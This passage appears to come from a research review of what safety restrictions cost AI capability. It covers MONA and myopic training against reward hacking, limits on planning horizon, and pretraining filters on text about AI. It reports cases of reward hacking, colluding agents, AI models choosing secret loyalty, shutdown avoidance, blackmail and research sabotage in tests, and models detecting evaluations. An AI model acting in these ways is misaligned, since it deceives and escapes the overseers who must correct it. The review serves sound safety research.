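The 88-point drop with learned approval came from weaker approval or too little training. It doesn't measure how much the agent lost by planning less far ahead, because the horizon in that run was 1, as it is in standard MONA. Heath trained the best version for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and attributes the low score to insufficient optimization. The absence of hacking is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails to push one box into a hole is unlikely to work out how to block a camera and push two in.

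### Checking that the world requires planning

A simple world is useful for testing limits on planning only if planning further ahead improves performance there. Older work on game-playing agents suggests that it is easy to choose a world where it doesn't. Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, a DeepMind system that learns a model of its environment and searches through possible moves, in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*. They trained it on eight tasks, including Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and Go on a small board. During training they limited the search to one, two, three or five moves ahead, or left it unlimited.

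Planning clearly helped. With only one step of lookahead for learning and no search for choosing moves, agents typically got 46.7% of the way from random play to the full system's score. But search depth made little difference in most tasks, and searching two steps ahead gave reasonable results even in Sokoban and Go. In one maze game, deep search made the agent worse. Hamrick and colleagues concluded that many popular environments, including some that seem to require sophisticated reasoning, may not fully test it.

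Limiting MuZero's search is different from shortening its optimization horizon, so this doesn't show that a developer could limit planning with little loss of performance. Where the search stops, MuZero uses an estimate of all the reward still to come, which it learns from what happens later in its games. Even a two-step search can therefore serve a long-term plan. MuZero's formula resembles the M-step version of MONA, but with an estimate based on outcomes in place of the overseer's approval. To test a shorter optimization horizon, a developer would have to prevent later outcomes from shaping that estimate.

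In an experiment they later abandoned, Farquhar and colleagues ran a series of auctions between two agents, each of which was certain to value the item more in half of the auctions. They expected ordinary RL to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to prevent this. The ordinary RL agents tried several ways of colluding, including hiding their spending limits in their opening bids, but never settled on one and ended up bidding just as the MONA agents did. MONA showed no benefit because the ordinary RL agents had not learned the behavior it was supposed to prevent, and the researchers suspected a fault in the training setup. A test in a simple world can therefore be as uninformative as one on a small language model.

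### Strategies that no overseer would approve

Farquhar and colleagues expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition", since it doesn't maximize total reward. They worry more about excellent strategies that an overseer would miss, such as Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players first thought the move was a blunder and later considered it brilliant. An overseer who scored each move by how promising it looked would have discouraged it.

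The MONA team does not recommend training current systems with the method. They thought the reward hacking of 2025 was still detectable enough to fix case by case, and that developers should try better monitoring first. They make an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all. In a blog post about the method, they add that the trade-off between safety and performance needs more empirical work. When a reader asked for tests on tasks that had not been chosen because they could be hacked, the team replied that they had tried more realistic settings early on but had struggled to get even ordinary multi-step RL to work with language models.

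The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training would probably make AI systems much harder to develop and achieve little, because judging an action by its predicted results is much harder than waiting to see them. AlphaGo's developers needed only a rule for determining who had won. Ngo thinks the system would have taken years or decades longer to build if they had needed to know the value of every move in advance.

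Ngo doubts the benefit for a reason close to Carlsmith's: if an overseer approves of actions that lead to good long-term results, the agent does best by working out which actions those are, and so it learns to plan. The point can be made exactly. For any approval function A, ordinary RL with the reward

A(s, a) − γ · max A(s′, a′)

has the same best policy as myopic training on A. Here s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. With this reward, the long-run value of each action works out to be exactly A, so both agents choose the same actions.

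Supporters of myopic training can accept the mathematics and still see a benefit, because real overseers make mistakes. A small error in an ordinary reward can make an elaborate harmful plan worthwhile, whereas a small error in approval usually makes one action look slightly too good. For example, a boat-racing agent that earns points for hitting targets may learn to circle the same few forever, but an overseer judging each turn of the wheel would not approve of this. The coding and loan experiments support this argument, since the same imperfect rewards led to hacking under ordinary RL but not under MONA.

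Ngo also doubts that overseers can avoid manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to imagine the rest of the book, and the imagined propaganda may persuade them. If they can't imagine the book in that much detail, they may also be unable to judge a harmless ambitious plan. None of the three experiments tests this, because no overseer had to forecast anything so complicated. Farquhar and colleagues think a model might reason about its goals and take a single step that commits its future selves to them. Their training gives the model no incentive to do this, but they don't guarantee that it won't.

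### Why the cost in a gridworld may not carry over

MONA's cost and benefit both come from strategies that an agent could learn from outcomes but an overseer would not reward in advance, such as blocking a camera or playing Move 37. If the overseer could foresee everything, the only cost would be the effort of making the forecasts. The designers of a simple world decide which of these strategies it contains. Camera Dropbox contains a bad strategy that the overseer rejects but no brilliant one that the overseer misses, so it can't show the loss that worries Farquhar and colleagues most.

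A developer could build a world that contains both a way to cheat and a useful strategy that the overseer doesn't know about. For example, the grid might include an unmarked passage that lets the agent deliver a box in half the time. Comparing different horizons would then show how much useful speed the agent loses for each reduction in cheating. The overseer's errors should also be realistic. People may consistently undervalue unfamiliar strategies, which would cause a larger loss than random noise in approval, since noise sometimes favors those strategies.

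The general shape of the trade-off has a fair chance of carrying over to larger systems, because it follows from how training assigns credit. A longer horizon reinforces more strategies, both good and bad, that depend on distant rewards, and better approval reduces the need for a long horizon. However, a longer horizon can sometimes lower performance. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the choice that seems better over two steps turns out badly at the third. A developer should therefore test several horizons instead of assuming that performance rises steadily from the shortest to the longest.

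The size of the cost is much less likely to carry over, because it depends on the length of the task, the quality of the approval, and how many valuable strategies the overseer would miss, all of which are different in real work. The gridworld agent's foresight also comes only from its horizon and approval, so shortening the horizon directly limits its planning. A language model has already learned a good deal about planning from text written by people who plan, and it keeps much of that knowledge when a developer shortens the horizon in later RL. The cost of the restriction might therefore be lower than in a gridworld, but the restriction might also limit planning less.

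## Estimating the cost by argument instead of by training

The cost of a restriction depends on the work that a large model will do, so a developer can also estimate it by reasoning about that work, without training anything. They can calculate how small errors add up over a long task and the most an agent could lose by looking less far ahead, and they can consider whether paying customers need the restricted capacity at all.

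### How small errors add up over a long task

Suppose a restriction lowers a model's accuracy on a single step of work from 99% to 98%. On a benchmark of short questions, that looks like a trivial loss. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, show why it could matter much more on long tasks. They assume that every step has the same probability p of success, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single error ruins the task. As with the digits in the earlier arithmetic example, the probability of getting all H steps right is then p^H. Setting this equal to a target success rate s and taking logarithms gives

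H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For a success rate of 50%, a step accuracy of 99% gives a horizon of about 69 steps, and 98% gives about 34. The one-point loss has halved the length of task that the model can complete half the time. (This horizon counts steps, whereas METR's counts the time a human expert would need.)

The same one-point loss has very different effects on weak and strong models:

| Step accuracy without the restriction | Step accuracy with it | Horizon without it | Horizon with it |
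|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 6.6 steps | 5.9 steps |
| 99% | 98% | 69 steps | 34 steps |
| 99.9% | 98.9% | 693 steps | 63 steps |

When accuracy is high, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so doubling the error rate halves the horizon. A developer should therefore compare error rates, not accuracies. Distinguishing a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate fairly reliably takes about 2,300 steps from each version of the model, which is practical if a program can check each step.

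The formula can also be used to estimate the delay a restriction would cause. Sinha and colleagues cite METR's 2025 estimate that the horizons of frontier models were doubling every seven months. On that trend, a restriction that halved the horizon would set a developer back seven months, or less if progress has sped up since. The effect on a particular job depends on how many steps it has. The fall in per-step accuracy from 99% to 98% lowers the success rate on a five-step job from 95% to 90%, and on a 69-step job from 50% to 25%.

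### What happens when models carry out long plans

Real models don't satisfy these assumptions. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers supplied both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (which words to look up), so they tested only how reliably a model carries out a plan it is given.

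They tested models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. A model with a steady accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. First-turn accuracy was probably misleading, because adding a number to a total of zero takes no arithmetic. But accuracy also kept falling in later turns.

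To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns, inserting wrong answers at a rate they chose. The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Larger models handled a long record better when all the earlier answers were correct, but errors in it still made them less accurate. Qwen3 "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before answering, did not self-condition, even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons: reinforcement learning may have trained these models to complete the task instead of continuing the pattern, and the record they are given leaves out their earlier reasoning.

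Thinking also greatly increased the number of steps a model could do in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add even a handful of numbers. GPT-5 with thinking managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. Both are 2025 models, so these figures are weak evidence about the current frontier, but the large gap between results with and without thinking suggests that a restriction that interfered with thinking could greatly reduce how many steps a model can do.

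How much this changes the estimate depends on the job. If a single mistake ruins the job, self-conditioning makes no difference, because it begins only after the job has failed. Accuracy may still be lower late in a long task than at the start, so the developer should measure it there too. If the job tolerates a few mistakes, each extra error caused by the restriction can lead to others, and the formula underestimates the cost for models that don't think. Self-conditioning also seems to happen outside the artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs from three more realistic agent tests and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures on each test resembled it.

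Self-correction makes horizons longer but doesn't necessarily reduce the fraction of the horizon lost to a restriction. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of steps but repairs nine in ten of them. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, and its horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. If a restriction doubles the number of errors, the horizon still halves. If the restriction also weakens self-correction, so that the model repairs only eight in ten errors, the effective error rate is 0.4% and the horizon falls to 173 steps, a quarter of what it was.

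The experiments leave out planning, but a developer can extend the formula by giving planning decisions their own accuracy. Suppose a project has 190 routine steps, each with an accuracy of 99.9%, and 10 planning decisions, each with an accuracy of 97%. The model completes the project 61% of the time. If a restriction lowers planning accuracy to 94%, the completion rate falls to 45%, although the average accuracy over all 200 steps drops by only 0.15 points. The developer can't measure this drop in planning accuracy on a small model that cannot plan. But the formula can convert an assumed drop into a completion rate for whole projects, which is useful for checking how much a wrong assumption would matter.

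### The most an agent can lose by looking less far ahead

It is possible to limit the cost of a short horizon without assuming anything about accuracy. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, consider an agent that plans with a discount factor γ′ when its results will be judged with a larger one, γ. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax. If the agent knows exactly how its world works, the value it loses by planning with γ′ is at most

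(γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′)) · Rmax.

A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t in the true total but only γ′^t in the agent's. The proof adds up these differences over all future steps, which gives at most (1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ′)) · Rmax, the same as the expression above. The agent's total therefore understates the value of any policy by at most this amount. The agent picks the policy that is best by its own total, and that policy's true value is at least as high as the agent's total for it. So the true value of the best policy overall can be higher by no more than this amount.

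An agent with discount factor γ has a planning horizon of roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If the agent should use γ = 0.99 but is restricted to γ′ = 0.9, it plans about 10 steps ahead instead of 100. With a maximum reward of 1 per step, it could earn at most 100, and the bound allows it to lose 90 of that. In general, the bound allows the agent to lose the same fraction of the maximum total reward as the restriction removes from the horizon. Planning 50 steps ahead instead of 100 could lose half, and optimizing for a single step, with no overseer's approval, could lose 99%. A developer learns almost nothing from the bound, because it has to cover environments where nearly all the reward comes late and depends on early choices.

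A tighter bound has to take the structure of the task into account. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (2016), derived bounds of this kind, and Lefebvre and Durand (2024), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, refined one of them. The earlier version limits the loss to

a · κ · (γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − a))).

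Here a measures how much the agent's choice of action can change what happens next, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and κ is the largest difference in long-run value between any two situations, calculated with γ′. If a is 0.1 and κ is 1, the bound falls from 90 to about 8. If a is 1 and κ is at its maximum of 10, the bound is still 90.

Lefebvre and Durand give the example of a system that recommends products, which can safely ignore the future if today's recommendation has no effect on how customers respond to tomorrow's. In a software project, however, an early choice of database can affect months of later work. The structural bound is therefore most reassuring for jobs that need little planning anyway. Calculating it also requires knowing exactly how the world responds to each action, which nobody knows for real office work.

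### When a shorter horizon helps

Everything so far assumes that the agent predicts the consequences of its actions correctly. When it has to learn them from limited data, planning less far ahead can improve its results. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems, each with 10 states and 2 actions, and judged results with a discount factor of 0.99. The agents learned how each problem worked from 5 to 50 short sequences of random actions. The best discount factor for planning rose as the agents received more data, but it never averaged more than 0.65, which corresponds to a horizon of about three steps, compared with 100 steps for a discount factor of 0.99.

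The explanation is overfitting, in which a learner mistakes accidents in its data for real patterns. With a discount factor of 0, only the action with the highest immediate reward can be best in each state, so for given rewards there is just one policy to choose. As the discount factor approaches 1, at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies could be best, depending on how the world works. An agent with little data and many policies to choose from is likely to pick one that looks good only because of errors in its predictions. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a similar result for a bound on the loss in random problems. The bound was lowest for an agent that did not look ahead when there were fewer than 50,000 samples, and for one that used the full horizon when there were more than 900,000.

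How far ahead an agent should plan may therefore depend on how far ahead it can predict. *Certified World Models* (2026) compared the two on a simulated control task. The best planning depth was about half as far as the agent could predict reliably (41 steps out of 82 in one version and 78 out of 156 in another). This is a single toy task, and the overall test of the method was inconclusive.

If language models behave similarly, a trial on a small model could show an effect in the wrong direction. A small model predicts the results of its actions poorly, so a short horizon might raise its score by limiting its mistakes. A large model that predicts well would lose the benefit of planning further ahead. The developer would then see a gain in the trial but a loss at full scale, which is worse than seeing no difference in the trial. This is a conjecture, because the experiments used agents that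 plan with an explicit model of a tiny world.

### Tasks that defeat any fixed horizon

A short planning horizon can severely hurt performance on some tasks. *Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) studies an automated scientist that must answer a yes-or-no question. It can run an easy test that is only slightly better than guessing, or build a series of tools, the last of which makes an exact test possible. Building a tool gives no information about the answer. The scientist chooses each action by how much information it expects to gain within a fixed number of steps, so if the series takes more steps than that to build, building the first tool looks worthless.

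Suppose the scientist looks two steps ahead. The exact test requires three tools that cost 3 units each, plus 1 unit to run, for a total of 10. The cheap test also costs 1 unit to run and needs no tools, but it is right only 51% of the time, so reaching 99% confidence takes about 5,600 runs. A scientist that always prefers some information to none will keep running the cheap test and never start on the tools. The total cost grows without limit as the cheap test becomes less informative. Hassoon and Dredze prove that for every fixed lookahead, some task makes such a planner cost arbitrarily more than the best possible one.

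In simulations with two tools and a budget of 30, a planner that considered what the tools would make possible reached the required confidence in all 100 cases, using 9.2 of the budget on average. A planner that maximized information one step at a time succeeded in none and never built a tool. Occasional random actions would eventually let the one-step planner succeed in the simplest version of the problem, but not if the useful tools were hidden among many useless ones.

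The theorem does not mean that a short horizon fails on every task. A planner that looks a little further ahead can solve any particular example, and Hassoon and Dredze say they have not shown that real scientific problems are like these examples. The theorem also covers only planners that judge an action by the information it will bring within the horizon. It does not apply to planners that have a separate estimate of an action's later value, such as MONA's approval. If the overseer understands why the first tool is worth building, the agent will learn to build it.

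A developer could apply this by going through the jobs they expect a model to do and looking for preparation that takes substantial time or resources but brings no immediate benefit, such as building test equipment or reorganizing a large program. They could then ask whether an overseer would recognize the value of that preparation. A short horizon is likely to reduce performance most on jobs where the overseer would not.

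### Whether paid work needs long-range planning

Some safety researchers think a limit on planning could reduce an AI's commercial value very little, because nobody would pay for the most dangerous plans. In the classic story of an AI that turns the universe into paperclips, the AI works hard now to get paperclips billions of years later. Customers today would find that AI no more useful than one that plans a few months ahead.

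For some jobs, researchers can measure the point beyond which looking further ahead no longer helps. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty, Battery Design* (2026) does this for programs that schedule battery use. Profit rises as the program looks further ahead, then levels off at what the paper calls the effective planning horizon. A limit on foresight set beyond that point would not reduce profit on this job, and researchers can find the point without training a language model.

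A planning limit of billions of years, or even of ten, is far looser than the limits of one or a few steps that researchers have tried in training. Between a minute and a year, someone would pay for almost every extension of an agent's planning horizon, so competition would push developers to keep extending it. Nobody knows how to impose a precise limit of, say, three months, and such a limit might prevent little harm, because an AI with a three-month plan would still have a reason to stop people from interfering during those three months. The argument that nobody would pay for long plans therefore supports a low cost mainly for limits that are loose and hard to enforce.

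An opposing argument begins with a skill that one alignment researcher calls "stepping back", which means dropping an approach that no longer looks promising, returning to the larger goal and choosing another approach. A person does this when they abandon one method of proof for another, or stop fumbling for a light switch and fetch a flashlight. An agent could not complete a long task if it never stepped back, because it would follow its first idea to the end, however bad it was, or if it stepped back constantly, because it would make no progress. Ideally, an agent would step back exactly when doing so would change its plan.

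If this is right, long tasks need a skill that could also undermine an agent's alignment. The skill is useful at every level, from looking for a light switch to choosing a research project, so training on varied tasks might teach it in a very general form. The agent might then apply it to the instruction to do what its developers want, and consider whether following that instruction still serves its deeper goals. Removing the skill would be safe but would ruin the agent's performance on long tasks.

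The researcher who made this argument is unsure of it because it depends on several steps that must all hold. People are a partial counterexample because they are very useful and good at changing tactics, yet often spend years on a career they would leave if they thought about it. A critic replied that most careers don't fail often enough to make people reconsider them, whereas difficult research fails all the time. The researcher agreed that this weakened the comparison.

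One compromise would be to train an agent to notice recent mistakes quickly but not to revisit decisions made long ago. It would sometimes get stuck, and someone would have to restart it. If that happened on one project in 20, and each restart cost as much as a whole project, the restriction would raise total costs by about 5%. The critic thought the figure would be much higher, because an agent that can't recognize an old mistake can't solve hard problems. Developers could investigate this by copying an agent partway through a task, telling one copy to reconsider its approach, and checking whether it changes course and does better than the other copy. If it often does, the original agent was not reconsidering enough, and a restriction that made it reconsider even less would probably be expensive.

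The two arguments are compatible, because one is about how far ahead an agent plans and the other is about how readily it revises its plans. An agent that never plans beyond this week still has to notice when this week's plan is failing. Limiting how far ahead an agent plans could therefore make it only slightly less useful for many jobs, if it can still revise its plans. Neither argument establishes whether training can limit the first ability without harming the second, which would have to be tested by experiment.

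### Whether useful work needs situational awareness or strategic reasoning

How much situational awareness helps a model may depend on whether the model is predicting text or acting in the world. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that understanding its own place in the world does little to help a model predict text, although this can change once developers add reinforcement learning. Jacob Pfau objected in a comment that a model could better predict its training text if it knew how developers selected that text. It could also use knowledge of itself to predict what other AI systems write or what machine-learning papers report. Pfau expected the advantage to grow as developers select text more strictly. Hubinger replied that situational awareness is relevant to pretraining, but less so than to training in which a model acts directly in the world.

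Even if Pfau is right, the effect on average loss could be tiny. For example, if understanding its situation improves a model's predictions by 0.1 nats on one token in a thousand, its average loss improves by only 0.0001 nats, 1/200 of the 0.02-nat side cost in the earlier example. A developer who judged a restriction by pretraining loss would conclude that it did no harm. But the model might need to understand its situation to do some of the work customers pay for.

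What an agent needs to know about itself depends on the job. A calendar assistant needs only a few facts that fit in a prompt. An agent that helps engineers train and test new models needs to know, at least in general terms, how developers train models and how a model could recognize a safety test. A developer could therefore sort its expected revenue by what each job requires. If 90% came from jobs like managing calendars and 10% from AI research, a model trained without text about AI might do the first group of jobs with little lost revenue, while the second group would need a different model or extra training. This could underestimate the lost revenue, because general knowledge about AI may help an agent in less obvious ways, such as judging how far to trust another AI's work.

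Strategic reasoning is much harder to do without. Negotiating, teaching, selling and writing a persuasive letter all require predicting how others will respond, and predicting how an overseer will respond takes the same skill. Removing environments that reward fooling a grader might still sacrifice little capability if the model can learn about people from its other training, but then it might learn to predict its overseers from that training too.

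### A formal theory of the alignment tax

Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, offers a mathematical way to describe this overlap between useful and dangerous skills and predict how the tax changes as models grow. Young assumes that a model represents safety and each capability as directions in its activation space. Making the model safer means shifting its activations in the safety direction, and the tax depends on how much that direction overlaps with the capability directions. If the safety direction has length 1, the tax rate τ is the squared length of the part that lies within the space spanned by the capability directions.

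With a single capability at an angle α to the safety direction, τ is cos²α. At 90°, τ is 0, and the developer can improve safety without affecting the capability. At 60°, τ is 0.25. If the developer can shift the activations by up to a distance B, the largest safety gain that leaves the capability unchanged is B·√(1 − τ). At 60°, this is 87% of the gain available when the capability is allowed to change.

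The tax rate squares the overlap, which removes its sign, so the rate is 1 whether the two directions are identical or opposite. Under Young's formula for the trade-off, safety and capability rise together if the directions are identical, and a gain in safety requires a loss of capability only if they are opposite. Young, however, describes any gain in safety at a rate of 1 as requiring a loss of capability. A developer would therefore need to know the sign of the overlap as well as its size.

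Young predicts that the tax rate will change with the width of the model, d, which is the number of values in its activations at a given layer:

τ = τ₀ + R(d).

The constant τ₀ comes from skills that overlap because of what the tasks require. Young's example is persuasion and manipulation, which both involve modeling a reader's beliefs. R(d) comes from unrelated skills that overlap only because the model has to fit many directions into limited space. If those directions are random, R(d) is roughly the number of unrelated capabilities divided by the model's width, d. With 40 unrelated capabilities, R(d) is about 0.04 at a width of 1,000 and 0.01 at a width of 4,000. R(d) doesn't shrink if the number of capabilities grows as fast as the width.

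This split resembles the one between targeted costs and side costs. The theory's optimistic claim, that scale reduces the tax, applies only to something like the side cost. The targeted cost rises as models become able to acquire the capacity, and the theory can't predict that rise because it defines a capability's direction by how the score changes when the activations change slightly. If no small change lifts the score off the floor, there is no direction and so no tax rate to extrapolate. The theory also describes small adjustments to an existing model, such as safety fine-tuning, whereas removing text from pretraining may produce a model with quite different representations.

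Young reports no experiments. The paper lists earlier findings that fit the theory, such as safety training affecting reasoning more than other skills, but Young does not count them as evidence because they would fit many other theories too. The paper proposes measuring the tax rate for each task in models of several sizes to see whether it keeps falling or levels off. A developer could try this for evaluation awareness with models of 7 billion parameters or more, which already have some of that capacity. For long-horizon planning, the test would have to wait until models can complete long tasks.

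## Removing text about AI from training data, tested small and then larger

Tice and colleagues tested one restriction on situational awareness by training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on data with text about AI removed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reports a follow-up on a larger model, but that study added text instead of removing it. The two studies are therefore much weaker evidence about how the restriction's effects change with model size than they first appear.

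### Two reasons to remove text about AI

One reason to remove text about AI from training data is to keep a deceptive model from learning how people train, test and inspect it. The main drawback raised in the original proposal is the loss of machine-learning papers. Training on code may improve a model's general reasoning, and technical papers might do the same, in which case removing them would weaken the model at work unrelated to AI. The proposal accepts that loss. If it proved too great, developers could perhaps have existing models write plausible but subtly wrong text about alignment as a replacement.

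A critic called filtering entire sites too crude and suggested using a language model to search the data for narrow topics, such as how developers plan to test AIs for deception. Cam (2026), the first author of *Alignment Pretraining*, similarly argues in *Models probably should not know so much about how we train* that laboratories should probably filter out details of specific training environments, evaluations and oversight mechanisms when they pretrain potentially dangerous models. Cam acknowledges that the case relies heavily on intuition and conceptual argument, and says experiments are under way.

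The other reason to remove text about AI is that much of it describes AI behaving badly. A model trained on many stories about murderous computers and papers warning about deceptive AI may learn that AI is expected to act this way. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

These aims require different filters, because a paper on monitoring a model's reasoning may not describe any misbehaving AI, and a novel about a murderous computer may not mention testing. They also require different measurements. A filter that limits knowledge should make the model worse at recognizing tests. A filter that changes expectations should make the model choose harmful actions less often, even if its knowledge of testing is unchanged.

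A small trial suits the second aim better, because a model can learn what an AI character usually does next even if it is too weak to use what it reads about testing.

### The filter on a 6.9-billion-parameter model

Tice and colleagues used a two-part blocklist that caught general discussion of AI and negative descriptions of intelligent nonhuman characters, such as HAL 9000. The filter therefore served both aims, although it left basic knowledge about AI in place.

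They then gave their models 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it faithful to its developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own values. The misaligned action always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. These are the rates at which the models chose the misaligned action before post-training:

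| Model | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% |
| Text about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Text about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering lowered the rate by 14 points on one set and 18 on the other. A model that answered at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first option, because Tice and colleagues averaged over both orders of the answers. The starting rate of 45% is near that level, so the unfiltered model may have been close to indifferent on many questions. Indifference can't explain the filtered model's scores of 31% and 22%.

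The filtered model's average benchmark score was one point lower, but the losses were uneven. Scores on exam questions and school mathematics did not change. The largest drop was 5 points, on a test of whether the model understands the letters in words. That skill has no obvious connection with AI, and the drop could be a side effect of the filtering or chance.

None of the seven benchmarks requires knowledge of how developers train or test AI, so they can't show how much of that knowledge the filtered model lost. The question set measures which action a model prefers, so a drop in misaligned choices doesn't show whether the filtered model knew less about its own testing. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so another group could give the filtered and unfiltered versions the format-controlled prompts that Nayan and colleagues used. Models of about this size already have some evaluation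 awareness, so the comparison would have a fair chance of detecting a difference.

There is some evidence that models that know how benchmarks are designed behave more safely on them, even in answers that never mention a test. If so, successfully filtering out that knowledge could make a model look less safe in testing without changing how it behaves in real use.

### Adding text about well-behaved AI

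The fall in the misalignment rate from 45% to 9% came from adding text, without any filtering. For each question drawn from an article, Tice and colleagues generated about 2,800 documents that show an AI taking the aligned action in a similar situation and explain why. These documents made up about 1% of the training tokens. They wrote no such documents for the textbook questions, but the misalignment rate on those questions still fell from 40% to 6%.

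When Tice and colleagues combined filtering with the added documents, the model did about as well as with the added documents alone, so on this test filtering brought little further benefit once the training data included enough text about well-behaved AI. They point out that their added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model's training data contained almost no examples of an AI facing such a choice.

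The added text also lowered benchmark scores more than the filter did, by 2 to 4 points on average. The 4-point figure, the study's upper limit on lost capability, comes from the model that received the documents throughout training. That model lost 11 points each on tests of easy science questions and physical common sense. Tice and colleagues suspect that part of the loss came from disturbing a dataset its makers had tuned for those benchmarks.

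All the models then went through the same post-training. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the article questions, compared with 9% for the model with added aligned text. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra text about misaligned AI also behaved better than the unfiltered one. Training on text about bad behavior may make that behavior easier to identify and suppress in later training. If that is right, removing such text could make post-training less effective, which would offset some of the filter's benefit.

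Developers can add text late in training. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by inserting documents only during midtraining, roughly the last 10% of training before post-training. They also tried a short extra run at the end on a billion tokens, half of them from new documents. After post-training, that model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout.

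To test a filter properly, a laboratory has to pretrain another large model, because a model that learned about AI testing in pretraining will retain what it learned even if midtraining omits the topic. The laboratory can test added text on an existing large model for a small fraction of the cost of training that model, so the experiment with added text is much easier to repeat at a larger scale.

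### OpenAI's test on a larger model

OpenAI started with a model that had finished ordinary pretraining and was the size of its reasoning model o4-mini. One copy trained on 230,000 of the documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), a second trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and a third skipped this step. All three then trained on mathematics, coding and question answering, first with worked examples and then with reinforcement learning. The researchers left out safety training so that it could not hide or amplify the documents' effect.

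The three models had similar scores on difficult science questions and competitive programming, so the documents did no measurable harm to general capability. On the questions written by Tice and colleagues, the model trained on aligned documents was the most aligned, followed by the model with no added documents and then the one trained on misaligned documents, as expected. But the gaps were smaller than in the original study, and all three models were much better aligned. The gaps were smaller still on the textbook questions, which are less similar to the added documents.

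This order did not hold on seven chat tests, which covered behaviors such as deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations and willingness to remove safety checks. The models trained on aligned and misaligned documents scored about the same on five of them. The model trained on aligned documents did better on a blackmail scenario, and the one trained on misaligned documents did better on a test of concern for human well-being. Both did at least as well on every test as the model with no extra documents. OpenAI's researchers suggest that training on documents about alignment makes the topic more prominent to the model, however the AI in the documents behaves. They also raise the less reassuring possibility that the documents make a model better at detecting tests.

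The three models' average scores did not differ significantly on agentic tests, in which the model takes actions. These tests included chances to break rules secretly and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating.

### Why the two studies can't isolate the effect of size

Too much else changed between the experiments to conclude that the benefit found in a small model disappeared in a larger one.

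| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | Similar in size to o4-mini |
| Added text | About 5.5 billion tokens throughout training, or 500 million late | About 340 million tokens |
| How it was added | Mixed with other text | On its own, after pretraining |
| Later training | Worked examples and preference comparisons, some about safety | Worked examples and reinforcement learning, none about safety |
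| Tests | Mainly two-option questions | The same questions, plus chat and agentic tests |
| Tested removing text? | Yes | No |

The effect may have disappeared in agentic tests more because of the tests than because of the model's size. Tice and colleagues could not run comparable tests because their models lacked the necessary skills, such as using tools. A small model with those skills might also have shown no effect. To isolate the role of size, researchers would have to add the same share of documents to the training data of models of several sizes, give them all the same later training, and compare them on tests that even the smallest can do.

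Work at Anthropic also makes size alone an unlikely explanation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character Anthropic wants Claude to have. In an agentic test, the model resorted to blackmail in 19% of runs, down from 65%. In a separate experiment with one of Anthropic's smaller production models, improvements from the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

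The content of the documents may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's documents describe an AI choosing an action in a particular scenario, while Anthropic's describe a character and the reasons behind its choices. The reinforcement learning also differed, since Kutasov and colleagues used tasks that target harmlessness. Experiments on two open 32-billion-parameter models suggest that later training matters a great deal. Anthropic taught the models a set of behavioral principles through documents, then fine-tuned them on examples of aligned behavior. Misaligned actions in agentic tests fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in the other, and neither step alone reduced them nearly as much. Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence about how their own methods scale.

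Kutasov and colleagues did find support for the idea that models learn expectations from text about AI. In a fictional scenario, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research more often when the AI had a name other than Claude. They think that when a situation falls outside a model's safety training, the model reverts to what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave. This suggests that depictions of AI matter in large models too, but it doesn't show that removing the bad ones would help.

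### How a filter's effects might change with scale

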